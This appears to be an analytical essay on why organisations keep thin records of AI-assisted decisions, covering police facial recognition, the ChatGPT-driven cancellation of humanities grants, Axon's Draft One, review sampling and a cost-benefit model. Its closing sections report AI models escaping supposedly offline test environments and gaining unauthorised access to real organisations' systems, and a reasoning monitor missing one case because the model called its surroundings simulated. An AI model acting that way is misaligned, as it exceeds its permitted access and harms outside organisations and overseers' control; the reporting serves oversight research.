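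Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds* cites a newspaper's figures showing that Miami police used the software 2,500 times over four years, in cases that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned that the police had used it. If that share holds for all 186, about 174 did not. Police in other cities may disclose its use more or less often, since these figures come only from departments that released their records.

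A police report can leave out a facial recognition match without stating anything false. Suppose the software compares a shop camera's image of a thief with a database of photographs and returns one of a man who looks like the thief. A detective shows the shop assistant this photograph alongside those of five people who look less like the thief, and the assistant picks the man. The report correctly states that a witness identified the suspect. A judge would take this as independent evidence, although the software had already selected the man for his resemblance to the thief. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

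The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* describes police officers who treated a facial recognition match as evidence of guilt and did little or no further investigation. The officer's signature on such an arrest is little more than a formality, and a report that omits the match also hides how much the officer relied on it. A defence lawyer who doesn't know about the match can't ask how clear the image was, how many other faces the software returned or why the detective chose this one.

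US prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defence, but courts disagree on whether this includes a facial-recognition match. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. It concluded that nobody can know the total number of false arrests, because police and prosecutors rarely reveal that they used the software.

The searches left records, which made it possible to count 2,500 of them in Miami. The gap was in the arrest reports, the documents that defendants and judges read. The EU's AI Act addresses this gap more directly, since it will require an entry in the police file each time a force searches recorded footage for a face.

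### The cancelled humanities grants

The most detailed public account of AI advice on a decision that a person signed comes from a lawsuit. In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants to scholars, museums and other organisations, worth over $100 million in total. The cancellation letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal judge ruled the cancellations unlawful (McMahon, 2026). Her opinion uses emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how they happened.

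The president had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the agency's staff rated each grant by how closely it related to DEI. Justin Fox worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending. To find more grants to cancel, he submitted the short description of each grant that staff had rated "N/A" to ChatGPT. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

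ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum, because the planned exhibition would be "inclusive", and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. The words "at all" in the question made a yes more likely, so a log of only the answers would have left out an important part of the reason for them.

McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, and he testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and a colleague rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the letters and put McDonald's name at the bottom, which McMahon called "a fig leaf". They sent the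 letters from outside the agency's official email system.

Neither Fox nor the government could point to a case in which he had disagreed with one of ChatGPT's rationales and spared the grant, though he described its answers as only an "intermediary step". McMahon counted 1,057 grants that the government cancelled solely because of a supposed link to DEI. Anyone checking the answers would have rejected some, because they included errors as plain as the one about the whaling museum.

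The government first gave the court an official record of 27 documents, which did not explain who had chosen the grants or how. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, the government produced about 3,700 more, which showed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The AI's part was unusually well documented, because a spreadsheet held both the descriptions Fox submitted to ChatGPT and its answers. A scholar who had lost a grant could see this spreadsheet only after a year of litigation.

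The government also argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. She also rejected the claim that DOGE had only advised the agency. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. Her ruling rests on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority, so it does not create a general duty to record AI advice.

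### AI tools the employer has not approved

Many managers may know as little as McDonald did about the tools used to prepare the papers they sign. An employee can open a public chatbot on a private phone or account without asking anyone, a practice often called "shadow AI". The employer then has no record of the tool in its inventory or logs, and the only transcript may be in the employee's own account.

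This also limits freedom-of-information laws, which let people request information that a public body holds. Suppose a minister uses a personal account to ask a chatbot which of two towns should get a new prison, then signs a decision choosing one. A request could reach that conversation only if the minister had kept it and the ministry both knew about it and accepted that it was official business. Even then, the transcript would not show whether the chatbot's answer changed the minister's mind.

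Surveys can measure how common unapproved AI use is, but they usually count people rather than decisions. If 400 of an insurer's 1,000 employees admit using an unapproved AI tool in the past year, perhaps 390 of them polished emails or translated letters, and ten pasted in claims and asked whether to pay. The survey would put use at 40%, although only 1% of employees had used AI on a decision about a customer. But if each of those ten settles 500 claims a year, the tool may have influenced up to 5,000 decisions, and the survey would not show that either.

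Companies that sell software for detecting unapproved tools have a reason to publish alarming figures. An independent survey avoids that problem but still relies on employees to admit to something that may break the rules. To learn whether these tools affected consequential decisions, a researcher would do better to sample recent refusals, promise the staff anonymity, and ask what they consulted for each one.

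### Is advice only advice?

Organisations can argue that advice is not a decision, and that whoever signs is responsible for the result, whatever they consulted. Loan officers have always asked colleagues, read newspapers and relied on rules of thumb without having to record it all. A duty to record every consultation would fill the files with trivial entries and might discourage people from seeking help with hard cases.

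Much everyday use of AI does not need to be recorded. If a loan officer asks a chatbot to explain an accounting term, the bank has no reason to keep the answer, just as it would not record her looking the term up in a dictionary.

The reply is less convincing in the cases above because it depends on a person weighing the advice. If Cigna's former staff are right, its doctors never saw the patients' records and had nothing to weigh the software's result against. SCHUFA gave almost exactly the same reply, and the CJEU rejected it for lenders who draw strongly on the score. Fox's "intermediary step" was another version, and he had no example to support it. Reporters and plaintiffs picked the cases above because something seemed to have gone wrong, so they don't show how common nominal approval is.

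Police have a better case, because they can compare a facial recognition match to an anonymous tip, which only tells them where to start looking. The comparison is fair if detectives then find the stolen goods in the suspect's flat, but not if the only other evidence is a line-up built around the software's choice, because that evidence depends on the match it is supposed to confirm.

The case for recording advice is also stronger when it comes from AI than from a colleague. A colleague influences a few decisions, whereas Fox put the same question to ChatGPT about hundreds of grants. A colleague can also explain the advice later, but nobody can reliably recover a chatbot's answer by asking again, because the company may have changed the model, and even the same model can answer differently. The chatbot's advice is already in writing, so keeping it takes little effort.

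A workable rule would be to record the advice whenever software has assessed the particular person or case and the signer saw the result before deciding. That would cover the score of 58, the face match and ChatGPT's assessment of the whaling museum, but not the accounting term. A short entry could give the question, the answer, the software version and what the signer did with the answer. It would have to go in the file on the decision, because in Miami and in the grants case the records existed but were kept elsewhere.

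It is harder to say whether a summary counts as advice. A chatbot that condenses an 80-page asylum file into one page gives no opinion on the claim, but if it leaves out a medical report, an official who reads only that page will decide without seeing the report. Keeping the summary with the file would let an appeal judge notice what was missing.

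## Why an organisation may prefer to keep no record

Keeping a one-page summary in an asylum file costs almost nothing, so lack of storage would be a poor reason to delete it. An official might have a stronger reason, which is that the page could later help someone prove the decision wrong. This gives an argument for the worry that consequential decisions have the weakest records:

1. Organisations can choose, within limits, what to record about their AI decisions.
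2. Whoever makes that choice pays for what the records reveal.
3. The higher the stakes of a decision, the more a damaging record can cost.
4. Organisations therefore record less as the stakes rise.

Organisations can't always avoid leaving a record. Laws require some records, and other people hold copies that the organisation can't delete. When a bank refuses a credit applicant, for example, she has the refusal letter, and the credit bureau may have its own log of the bank's query. But laws rarely specify what a log must contain, and organisations often judge for themselves whether the rules cover their system. A bank usually has to keep some record of a refusal, but it can often decide how much that record explains.

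The person who decides what to record may also not be the one who bears the liability. An engineer who sets up a log at a bank wants to find faults quickly. If a court orders the bank to pay damages four years later, the money comes out of someone else's budget, so she has little reason to log less. Conversely, a manager may avoid a record that would help his employer because it would embarrass him, as when bankers discuss business on private messaging apps. Fear of liability is most likely to discourage record-keeping where the same person controls the record and answers for the liability, as a company's lawyer often does.

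Higher stakes also make a record more valuable. A bank keeps more detailed records for a €1 million mortgage than for a €500 overdraft, because it may have to prove the terms, satisfy a regulator or defend the decision in court. If the decision was sound, those records are the bank's best evidence. Higher stakes therefore discourage record-keeping only if the potential harm from a damaging record grows faster than the benefits of keeping records.

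### Comparing the costs and benefits

Suppose an organisation cares only about money. It would keep a record of a decision if

b + q(d + s) > c + qL

where

- b is the record's everyday usefulness, for example in finding faults
- q is the chance that someone challenges the decision
- d is the record's value in the organisation's defence
- s is the penalty for having no record
- c is the cost of making and keeping the record
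- L is the liability that the record adds.

L covers only the extra liability, since the organisation might lose the case even without the record.

Suppose an insurer's software has refused a claim. There is a 5% chance of a challenge, in which a record of the decision would be worth £20,000 to the insurer's defence but add £100,000 in liability. The record has negligible everyday use and costs almost nothing to keep. If there is no penalty for a missing record, keeping one has an expected benefit of £1,000 (5% of £20,000) and an expected cost of £5,000 (5% of £100,000), so the insurer keeps nothing. If a missing record would cost the insurer £90,000 in a challenge, the expected benefit rises to £5,500 (5% of £110,000) and the insurer keeps the record. Keeping it becomes worthwhile once the penalty exceeds £80,000, the difference between the added liability and the record's value in defence.

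The chance of a challenge makes no difference here, because it multiplies everything on both sides of the comparison. It matters only when the record has some everyday use. If the record saves the insurer £50 more than it costs to keep, and there is no penalty, the insurer will keep it as long as it expects fewer than one challenge in 1,600 decisions. An organisation that has never faced a lawsuit may therefore keep candid records because they are useful day to day, and stop after its first lawsuit.

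To see what higher stakes do, suppose that the record of a sound decision is worth 60% of the amount at stake in defence and adds liability of 10%. For a doubtful decision, the figures are 20% and 100%. With a 5% chance of a challenge, £50 of net everyday usefulness and no penalty, the record is worth this much to the insurer:

| Amount at stake | Sound decision | Doubtful decision |
|---|---|---|
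| £500 | £62.50 gain | £30 gain |
| £100,000 | £2,550 gain | £3,950 loss |

Higher stakes give an organisation more reason to record a sound decision and less reason to record a doubtful one. The model therefore predicts that records will be missing for doubtful high-stakes decisions, not for high-stakes decisions in general.

The insurer can act on this difference only if it knows which decisions are doubtful before it chooses what to record. Engineers usually set up a log before the software has decided anything, so they must treat sound and doubtful decisions alike. Using the figures for £100,000 claims, logging everything pays as long as fewer than about four in ten decisions are doubtful, though the threshold would be lower if people challenged doubtful decisions more often. To leave out only the doubtful ones, someone has to find out what happened and then delete the record or choose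 not to write one.

A missing record can also count against an organisation. If insurers normally keep records of their sound decisions, a judge may reasonably suspect that an unrecorded refusal was unsound. The suspicion works as a penalty only if the judge knows that the insurer could have kept a record.

All these figures are invented, and few companies could estimate their own. The model is useful mainly for showing where to look for missing records.

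### Investigations that end without a report

The best evidence on whether people behave this way concerns cyberattacks. After an attack, a company often hires a law firm, which hires technical investigators. The lawyers can hear the findings, and so learn which cases are bad, before they decide whether anyone should write them down.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, report on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to list "all the screw ups".

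The exceptions fit the model well. Lawyers were more likely to want a report if the attack had succeeded despite good security, and less likely if the company's security was very poor, it had responded negligently or it expected a lawsuit. One said he asked for a full report only when the attack had affected nobody, because then nobody would demand to see it. Some lawyers also asked for reports when a client had to satisfy a demanding regulator, which is the effect a penalty for missing records should have.

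When investigators did write a report, lawyers influenced what it said. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Another lawyer kept recommendations out of reports, in case the client adopted three of nine and then suffered an attack that one of the other six would have prevented.

These habits make the record much less useful to the company in its everyday work. Forensic experts told Schwarcz and colleagues that fixing the weaknesses was harder without a final report. Companies still documented some work despite their fear of liability. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), people in the field generally thought that the benefits of preventive security work far outweighed the risk that someone would use its documents against the company. Reluctance to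 document was strongest after something had gone wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that interviews can't show how common a practice is. Some interviewees also suspected that law firms exaggerate the danger of written reports to stay in charge of the work. A person has to write the report after an attack, whereas software can log a loan refusal automatically, before anyone knows whether it was justified.

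### Legal privilege and the cost of writing things down

The lawyers' caution depends partly on privilege, the rule that lets a client keep some communications with a lawyer out of court. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a law firm's guide to the US rules, explains that privilege can extend to outside specialists whose help a lawyer needs to give legal advice. A related protection covers documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

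Two court rulings, including one in 2020 involving the bank Capital One, made lawyers doubt that privilege would protect investigators' reports. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now produced none. Another said that when the other side demands a report, "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'" In the model, the rulings increased the liability that a report might add.

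Legal privilege would probably do little to protect an ordinary AI log from disclosure. Courts ask whether a company would have created the document in the normal course of business, and a bank records its model's scores whether or not anyone sues. If the model misread two hundred applicants' incomes, the bank would have a better chance of protecting an investigation its lawyers ordered into the cause. An applicant might then obtain the misread figures but not the bank's explanation of the error.

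Stronger privilege could lead companies to write more, since they would have less to fear, but outsiders would see less of what they wrote. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose protecting the analysis companies produce after an attack but requiring them to disclose specified technical evidence. A similar rule for AI might protect a bank's frank discussion of a faulty model and still give applicants the inputs and scores from their own cases.

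### Penalties for destroyed evidence

Courts can punish a party that destroys evidence. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) governs lost electronic records. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists the three findings that a judge must make before imposing sanctions:

- the party should have kept the information because it expected or was involved in a lawsuit
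- it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it
- nobody can restore or replace it from another source.

The harshest sanctions also require intent. According to the National Law Review, a judge can dismiss the case or assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable (an adverse inference) only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains that before the rule changed in December 2015, federal courts disagreed about whether negligence was enough. The change did not affect physical evidence, so a company could still face a harsher test for a shredded paper file than for a deleted log.

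Suppose a US bank deletes its scoring logs after six months. If a refused applicant's lawyer threatens to sue in the fifth month, the bank must stop the deletion or risk sanctions. If the applicant first complains in the ninth month, the bank is probably safe, because it deleted the log before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. If the bank never logged the score, it had nothing to lose or destroy. The rule doesn't create a duty to keep records, let alone to make them, so a bank that never logged a decision may face no penalty.

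The threat of sanctions can also make companies keep too much. Gross argues in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions* that it leads them to preserve electronic information at great expense. A company could well keep millions of old emails in case a lawyer asks for them and still have an AI system that never records the score behind a refusal.

### Police reports without a first draft

One AI supplier, Axon, has explained why it does not keep records. Axon is an American company that sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces. It also sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports. The program transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model uses the transcript to write a first draft. The officer edits the draft, fills in gaps that the program has marked, and signs a statement that the report is accurate.

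Prosecutors use these reports to decide whether to charge someone, and judges use them to decide whether to release a suspect before trial.

EFF, a US digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 using police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the program did not save the AI's draft. An officer who copied the text into another records system and closed the window lost the original. An Axon product manager said in a recorded discussion that this was "by design" because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers and our attorney's offices". He added that customers would not have to worry about extra copies.

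Suppose an officer is accusing a suspect of taking a bag, and the suspect says "yeah" several times just to show he is listening. The AI program that drafts the police report might treat this as agreement and write that he admitted taking the bag. If that sentence is in the final report, his lawyer can dispute it by playing the recording. But if the first draft wasn't kept, the lawyer can't show whether the AI made the mistake or the officer added it, and nobody can count how often officers correct such errors.

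The manager's explanation is unusually direct evidence of motive, since companies rarely say publicly why they designed a product to keep less. It matches the liability in the model, because a defence lawyer can ask about any difference between the draft and the final report. Storage is very unlikely to have been the obstacle, as a draft is at most a page or two of text. The case also shows that the organisation that decides what to keep may not be the one directly affected. Axon designed the program, but the police and prosecutors whose business it wants would have had to deal with the drafts. Defendants have the most to gain from the drafts, but they are not Axon's customers.

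Another Axon executive defended the design by comparing Draft One to a word processor. The executive argued that officers who type their reports don't have to save every version, so officers who use Draft One shouldn't have to either. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of Axon's software and the officer, and that these two contributions should count as separate records.

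EFF has the better argument about the AI's first draft. An officer who deletes his own clumsy sentence knows what he meant by it, but he cannot explain why a program wrote that a man made a threatening gesture. Axon's comparison is more persuasive for later versions, which the officer revises much as he would in a word processor.

Police departments also had trouble finding out which reports officers had written with Draft One. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for such reports in 2024, Axon first told the department that it would have to search each user's log, but then supplied a list from information Axon tracked internally. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months with a keyword search, because it required each report to end with a sentence disclosing the use of Draft One. EFF found that Frederick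 could also find its reports while it used such a sentence, but not after it turned the setting off.

### California's law and Axon's new setting

California has since required police to keep the first draft. Senator Jesse Arreguín's bill, SB 524, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *SB 524*, a summary by the law firm AW Attorneys. In his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, Arreguín argued that a police report can influence whether the state takes away someone's freedom.

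*Penal Code section 13663*, as published by Public.Law, requires a report written with AI to name the program and carry the officer's signature. For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first AI draft and an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings went into the report.

An early version of the bill, as LegiPlex (2025) summarised it, would have required agencies to keep every draft. The final law requires them to keep only the draft that AI produced alone, which is roughly between EFF's position and Axon's. Lawmakers also specified that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This probably makes keeping the draft less of a liability, because a defence lawyer would find it harder to present a difference between the draft and the report as the officer changing his story.

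The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), reproduces the arguments on both sides. PORAC, a police association, objected that defence lawyers could use the disclosure of AI use to cast doubt on even a carefully checked report. It also objected to the cost of storage and staff time, and feared that an honest mistake in keeping drafts would look like misconduct. These concerns are reasonable. PORAC's claim that the law might cover spell-checkers is weaker, because the definition applies to systems that draft reports from recordings or an officer's dictation.

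The state's public defenders, who sponsored the bill, replied that agencies would only have to adjust Draft One's settings. EFF's findings contradict this, since the program had no way to keep the first draft at the time. When the governor signed the bill, EFF expected that Axon would have to change the product, officers would have to save drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using Draft One.

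Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a new setting for keeping original drafts, which the company planned to release in December 2025 in response to new legislation. The setting is off by default. Axon says this is to avoid storing drafts before an agency has updated its record-keeping policies. That is a sensible precaution for an agency with no such policy, but an agency outside California that does not turn the setting on will keep no drafts.

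The order of events fits the model, in which a penalty can reverse the choice to keep no record. Axon built the setting after some of its customers became legally required to keep drafts, and left it off for the rest. The size of the penalty is unclear because the section of the law sets no fine and does not specify what a judge should do if a draft is missing. The guide also does not show how many agencies have turned the setting on.

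The record has gaps even with the setting on. The program saves only the AI's unedited draft, so nobody can follow the officer's changes one by one. Officers can also dictate or type extra details for the AI to include, and the program records that they did so but not what they added. If the saved draft includes a line about the suspect smelling of alcohol, a reader can't tell from the draft whether that came from the officer's notes or from the AI misreading the recording.

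An agency can have the program delete drafts together with the recordings they came from. If the agency keeps recordings for two years and reports for ten, this option would delete the drafts eight years earlier than California's law allows. Axon tells agencies in this position not to use the option.

EFF's complaint that the reports are hard to find is partly out of date, since administrators can now list Draft One use across a whole agency. The log also includes the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether the officer made an arrest. If the program refuses to draft a report on a felony (a serious crime) and the officer then relabels the crime as a misdemeanour (a lesser one) to get a draft, a supervisor can see both attempts.

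Draft One is off by default for felonies and for any incident in which police made an arrest, although agencies can allow it for both. Palm Beach County permitted it only where there was no criminal charge. In an agency that keeps all the default settings, the drafts that disappear therefore come mostly from less serious incidents, and officers write the reports on the most serious ones themselves. Although the case is good evidence that a supplier may avoid records because of what they could reveal, it does little to show that records get worse as the stakes rise. There would be a serious gap if an agency allowed Draft One for felonies without turning on the setting that keeps drafts.

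Elsewhere, rules are still being developed. EFF counts California as only the second state, after Utah, to pass a law on AI-written police reports. Several Michigan departments use Draft One, and the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, was still writing a policy on police use of AI in October, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Prosecutors can also impose a penalty without a new law, as in King County, Washington, where the prosecutor's office refused to accept any police narrative written with AI.

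### Good reasons to keep less

An organisation may keep few records to protect people's privacy, without having anything to hide. A thief or a curious employee could misuse the personal data in a loan log, and European data protection law prohibits organisations from keeping such data for longer than they need it. Deleting a record can protect the applicant from misuse, but it also removes information that would help them.

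Cost is a weaker reason not to record rare, important decisions, because storing text is cheap. Keeping records can also add to legal costs, since lawyers in a lawsuit may have to read whatever a company has kept, and each extra million pages adds to the bill. A bank would save on both storage and legal review if it kept the inputs, score and outcome of every loan and deleted the thousands of log lines about pages loading.

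Records can also harm staff. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist some record-keeping. They argue that organisations often have to reorganise work before they can record it, and that people then adapt to the records. A log of how long a loan officer spent on each file may reveal approvals she gave with little or no review, but her manager can also use it to push her to work faster.

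Record-keeping can distort the decisions it documents. If a bank requires a written reason when a loan officer overrules a model's score, but not when she follows it, she has to do extra work each time she disagrees. When she is busy, she may accept a score she would otherwise have questioned. The bank could avoid this by asking for a short reason in both cases, or by recording her view before she sees the score.

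Chappidi and colleagues also found that record-keeping was widespread, and they note that records help organisations assess and debug their systems. This everyday usefulness may justify keeping a log regardless of the legal risk. That helps explain why organisations hold so many records that could embarrass them, such as Cigna's monthly scorecards of how fast its doctors cleared claims.

An outsider can partly test whether an organisation's stated reason for keeping no record is the real one. A company that says it deletes records of its refusals after 90 days to protect privacy should treat equally sensitive data the same way. If it keeps customers' browsing histories for five years to sell them things, privacy is probably not why it deletes the refusals. Similarly, a company that cites cost should cut its largest and least useful records first.

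### Records kept for show

Sociologists have another explanation for thin records that doesn't depend on fear of lawsuits. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep those structures only loosely connected to daily work. A company might set up an AI ethics board because its competitors have one, without changing what its engineers log.

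Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to US civil rights law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The law banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply, so they created equal-opportunity offices and written policies as visible signs of good faith. In later work, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly treated such offices and policies as evidence of compliance. AI law leaves similar room for interpretation, for instance by requiring companies to keep logs for an "appropriate" period.

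In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work those controls are supposed to govern. An auditor does this when they pass a bank because it has an approved policy for its models.

These accounts predict different patterns from the model's. If an organisation fears what its records might reveal, it should keep the fewest records where decisions were doubtful and lawsuits likely. If it keeps records mainly for show, it should have plenty of policies, assessments and signatures wherever outsiders look, and few records of what happened in individual cases, whether the decisions were good or bad. The cyberattack interviews fit the first pattern. The bank with a full impact assessment and no trace of the applicant's name would fit the second, although its engineers might have forgotten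 to log the decision.

A critic can apply the idea of compliance as display to almost any document, which weakens it. An employee or a court may also later hold a company to a policy it wrote for show. Edelman studied employers' responses to discrimination law, so her findings suggest how companies might treat AI rules but don't show how they actually do.

A check can become a formality. An officer using Axon's Draft One must sign a statement that he has reviewed the report, but he can sign without reading it. Axon therefore lets agencies insert obvious errors, such as a sentence about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", which the officer must remove before submitting the report. Agencies can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words.

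An officer could pass both checks without correcting any important errors. He could delete the squirrels and move a few sentences around, since the program counts moved words as changes. If the agency had kept the AI's first draft, a supervisor who compared it with the final report and listened to the recording would notice that he had left a false admission in place.

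## Which records anyone reads

A supervisor can catch the false admission only if she happens to pick that report. Palm Beach County's roughly 3,000 Draft One reports cover four months. Someone who checked twenty a week over that period would have read about 350, fewer than one in eight. Software that makes thousands of decisions a day leaves far more records for each reader, so it matters a lot how an organisation chooses which ones to read.

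The simplest way to choose which records to read is to draw them at random, giving each the same chance of selection, so the reader can estimate how common errors are. An organisation can also weight the draw by stakes, reading perhaps one mortgage refusal in five but one overdraft refusal in a thousand. It can have a program flag records that fit a pattern, such as an income below the minimum wage, or read only the cases that people complain about. Unlike the trace sampling described earlier, these methods delete nothing, so reviewers can go back to a record they skipped if it has not passed its deletion date.

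### Ten serious errors in a million records

Suppose software makes and logs a million decisions in a year, and ten of them contain a serious error that any reader would spot. Staff have time to read 1,000 records. If they choose the records at random, each error has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being read, and the chance of finding at least one is about 1% (1 − 0.999^10).

Now suppose the organisation has marked 5,000 decisions as high-stakes, and all ten errors are among them. If staff read 1,000 of those at random, each error has a one-in-five chance of being read, and the chance of finding at least one rises to about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Staff would have to read 200,000 records from the whole million to have the same chance.

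They would still find only two of the ten errors on average. Finding one is valuable mainly because it can prompt a search for others like it, such as the bank's two hundred other misread incomes. If the ten errors all have different causes, most of them will probably remain undiscovered.

A random sample with no errors can also show that a system is broadly reliable, but it can't rule out a few disastrous decisions. If 3,000 of the million decisions were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

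The advantage of reading by stakes depends on the marking, as these variations on the example show.

| Records that staff choose from | Errors among them | Chance that reading 1,000 finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 5,000 marked high-stakes | 10 | 89% |
| 5,000 marked high-stakes | 2 | 36% |
| 5,000 marked high-stakes | 0 | 0% |
| 100,000 marked high-stakes | 10 | 10% |

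If the marking misses all ten errors, staff who read only marked records would have done better to choose records at random. This can happen because the fault that causes a wrong decision may also cause the record to be marked wrongly. If a program misreads a €150,000 loan as €15,000, it may refuse the loan for the wrong reason and also record it as a small loan. Marking too many records is safer but spreads staff effort over more records, as the last row shows.

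A sensible compromise is to read 800 marked records and 200 drawn at random from the rest. If all ten errors are in the marked group, the chance of finding at least one falls only from 89% to 83%. The 200 unmarked records are very unlikely to include any of the ten errors, but reading them tests the marking. If 2% of the unmarked decisions should have been marked, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

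### Flags and complaints

A program can read all million records and pass the suspicious ones to staff. Suppose it catches nine of the ten errors but also flags 1% of the sound decisions. Staff then receive nine errors and about 10,000 false alarms. If they read 1,000 of these records at random, they have a 61% chance of finding at least one error.

They could add a second program to filter the flags. Such a program can be worth having even if it discards most of the real errors. Suppose it leaves 54 false alarms and four of the nine errors. Staff could then read all 58 remaining flags and find the four errors, whereas reading 1,000 unfiltered flags would find about one on average.

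Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses a filter of this kind to monitor its staff's use of AI. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also lost most of the true alarms. He worries less about random losses than about losses that follow a pattern. If the losses followed a pattern, one type of error would never reach a reader, however often it occurred.

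Complaints can reveal errors that nobody thought to program a check for. But few of the people affected complain. A job applicant whom software ranked 212th has no reason to, and Cigna expected only 5% of its patients to appeal.

The number of successful appeals against account bans says little about how many unappealed bans were wrong. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts for breaking its rules in the second half of 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. If 3% of the other bans were also wrong, the total would be close to 50,000. The true figure could be far lower, since many banned accounts may belong to spammers who open another account instead of appealing, or higher, if honest users gave up. Reviewing a few hundred unappealed bans at random would narrow the estimate. This matters more now because Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million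 accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests a model has to break into a fictional company's computers, inside an environment that is supposed to have no internet access. Each run leaves a transcript, the full text of what the model wrote and did, including its use of tools.

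Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

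Much of the delay was due to nobody reading the available transcripts. The earliest incidents took place in April, about three months before Anthropic started its review on 23 July. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day and began notifying the organisations on 27 July.

Reading a random sample of runs would probably have failed here, since 1,000 of the 141,006 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Complaints had already failed, because neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

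According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but in general it only had programs check a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had spent the spring tightening security and monitoring elsewhere, and concedes that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those built by outside partners.

Members of Congress were dissatisfied with the first account, and Casar's office sent a follow-up letter asking which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents.

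In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

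The missing runs were never in the group that Anthropic searched, so this was not a sampling error. Anthropic could not have found the January incident by reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully. The bank that reviewed every refusal in its files had the same problem, except that its missing refusals were never recorded, whereas Anthropic's missing transcripts were.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

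Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from its security researchers, other evaluations, training and the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, which would have taken people more than 400 working years at five minutes per transcript.

The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is considerably better evidence than the first scan provided, but Claude received only transcripts that had shown at least one of the signs in that scan. Finding all four known incidents is a useful but small test of the method, since a search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what the four incidents looked like.

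Even when a program reads the right transcript, it may not detect the problem. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One set, which examines a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident that most concerned the company. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true and found no harm to anyone. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

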